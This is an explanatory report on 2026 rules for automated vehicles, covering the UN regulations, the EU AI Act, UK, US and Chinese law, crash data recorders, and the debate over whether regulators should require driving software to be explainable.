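On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It approved two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of car before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

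As of December 2026, neither the Global Technical Regulation nor the UN Regulation is binding on manufacturers by itself. Countries that signed the treaty behind the Global Technical Regulation still have to bring parts or all of it into their own law, according to a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, is a draft. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the members of the treaty behind it object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

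Under both texts, a manufacturer must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the case must show the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the case. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, prove that their simulations and other tests are credible, and report critical and significant occurrences once the cars are in use, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

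The Federal Register notice sorts the draft's requirements into six groups: how the car drives, how it interacts with its users, how the manufacturer manages safety, how it tests, the safety case, and monitoring after release. None of the six covers whether people can understand how the model works. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This lets a manufacturer argue for an opaque model, though an assessor can still ask for an explanation when the other evidence is weak.

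The amount of evidence needed is still unsettled. In September 2026, delegates were reviewing guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the European Commission listed items for a second phase of work, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable (GlobalAutoRegs lists the documents).

### What the EU AI Act leaves to vehicle law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is weaker than requiring that people be able to follow how the system produced the output. The Act also imposes duties on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight.

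These duties apply to cars only indirectly, through the EU's existing law on vehicle approval, as *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) explains. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under that law, it must include the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. How much transparency a driving model needs therefore depends on vehicle rules that the Commission has yet to write or amend.

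It also depends on what counts as a "safety component". EU machinery law defines this as a part that the product can work without, and the law on lifts lists similar parts, such as a device that limits a lift's speed. A self-driving car can't work without its pedestrian detector, so the detector would not be a safety component under the machinery definition. The AI Act's definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues find it intuitive to include the AI at every stage of the driving software, but they want lawmakers to settle which systems count.

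*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* treats automated driving as high-risk under the Act without discussing this difficulty. Its list of the articles most likely to affect developers includes the high-risk requirements on risk management, data and human oversight, but omits the one on transparency.

A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires cars to perform safely across a range of conditions instead of passing a few fixed tests. Manufacturers must monitor cars in use, and authorities can retest cars already on sale.

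### Britain, the United States and China

Parliament passed the UK's Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Its standard, which resembles the UN's, is that authorised self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes one company answerable for how each authorised car drives, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent repeats, not to assign blame. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including what data companies will have to share. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

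In the United States, individual states do much of the regulation of automated driving, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* singles out California's rules on testing and operation as far-reaching. At the federal level, companies must report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed continuing this requirement with changes. In a later notice, NHTSA asked to continue it for three more years and said it had streamlined the reports to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. The reports describe the circumstances of a crash, but to find the cause, the agency has to ask further questions, as it has done with Tesla. If US regulators bring the UN text into federal rules, manufacturers would also have to write a safety case.

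China has turned the UN text into a national rule faster. It published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need one to. It will apply to new types of car from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry said it would add more detailed technical requirements to the UN rules, along with user training to prevent misuse. Wang Xuemei (2026) writes in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the additions include standardised test scenarios. These additions still concern what the car and its user do. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording.

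### What the car has to record

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder saves the car's movements and the severity of a crash when an event such as an airbag deployment triggers it. A data storage system for automated driving is always on and logs interactions between the driver and the system, which can show which of them was in control. The researchers warn that both may store too little data for an investigation, particularly when a car hits or narrowly misses a pedestrian or cyclist, which may not set off an airbag.

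The UN rules require the second kind of recorder, and delegates have argued over what it should store. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal that it keep camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party adopted a revised version. The proposed window, centered on the impact, would have covered all 5.6 seconds of the Tempe log. In San Francisco, where the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, it would have missed the end of the dragging unless another event had triggered a new recording.

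Images show what was in front of the car, but not how the software interpreted it. The Tempe investigators needed the software's classifications to find the faulty rules. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a proposal on recording "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A record of these objects would help most with a modular pipeline, since an end-to-end planner may not use them.

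Investigators also have to interpret the data. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that this often takes the manufacturer's help and special software, that the designs are proprietary, and that many investigators have no training in automated systems. A manufacturer under investigation may therefore be the only party able to explain the records. A requirement to store more data would not change that, but a published data format might.

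### Should the rules demand explanations?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues call for clear standards or regulations on what automated cars should explain and why. They argue for this partly because testing has limits. Test tracks use standard dummies, so a developer could tune a car to brake for those dummies without making it better at detecting real people in different clothes. The researchers also describe a model that forecasts people's paths sensibly, but forecasts a collision when someone shifts the recorded positions by less than 5 centimetres. Thousands of ordinary tests could miss a weakness like this.

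But they also explain why a requirement would be hard to write. Different people need different explanations, so it is unclear how a regulator would set a minimum. Researchers have no standard way to evaluate explanations, and an explanation may lead people to trust a machine too readily. If a car misclassifies a new type of vehicle, an explanation based on that classification will mislead whoever reads it. These are expert judgements from a workshop with 21 academics and a smaller group's literature review, and the study contains no new measurements.

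Other experts want the rules to stay neutral on technology. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads the university's research on safe autonomy, praised the UN rules for taking this approach. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey, gives a practical reason for neutrality. Data-based methods work for any design, so safety engineers can assess a new kind of network without first studying how it is built. The survey counts 102 relevant standards in development, and a rule tied to one type of network could be out of date before the standards that support it are finished. The survey also adopts a definition of safety assurance that includes making AI outputs explainable, even though the approach it recommends could succeed without that.

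Experiments on existing explanation methods support the neutral side, at least against a simple duty to explain. A company could meet a requirement for written reasons with a model like ORION, whose planned path hardly depends on the meaning of the sentences it writes, or a requirement for heatmaps with a method that only traces the edges in an image. Regulators would also have to demand a test of faithfulness, such as changing the stated reason and checking that the path changes to match. Researchers don't yet agree on how to score the result of such a test.

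Under neutral rules, a regulator can approve a car even if its maker can't diagnose the car's failures. A safety case may show convincingly that a network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 without helping engineers find out why it missed a particular pedestrian.

Regulators could require a company to show that it can diagnose faults in its driving system, instead of requiring the system to be readable. Before approval, the company's own engineers would have to find faults that an assessor had planted and predict the effect of each repair. They could use a modular pipeline, heatmaps, or only logs and repeated tests. However, the assessor would need deep access to the software.
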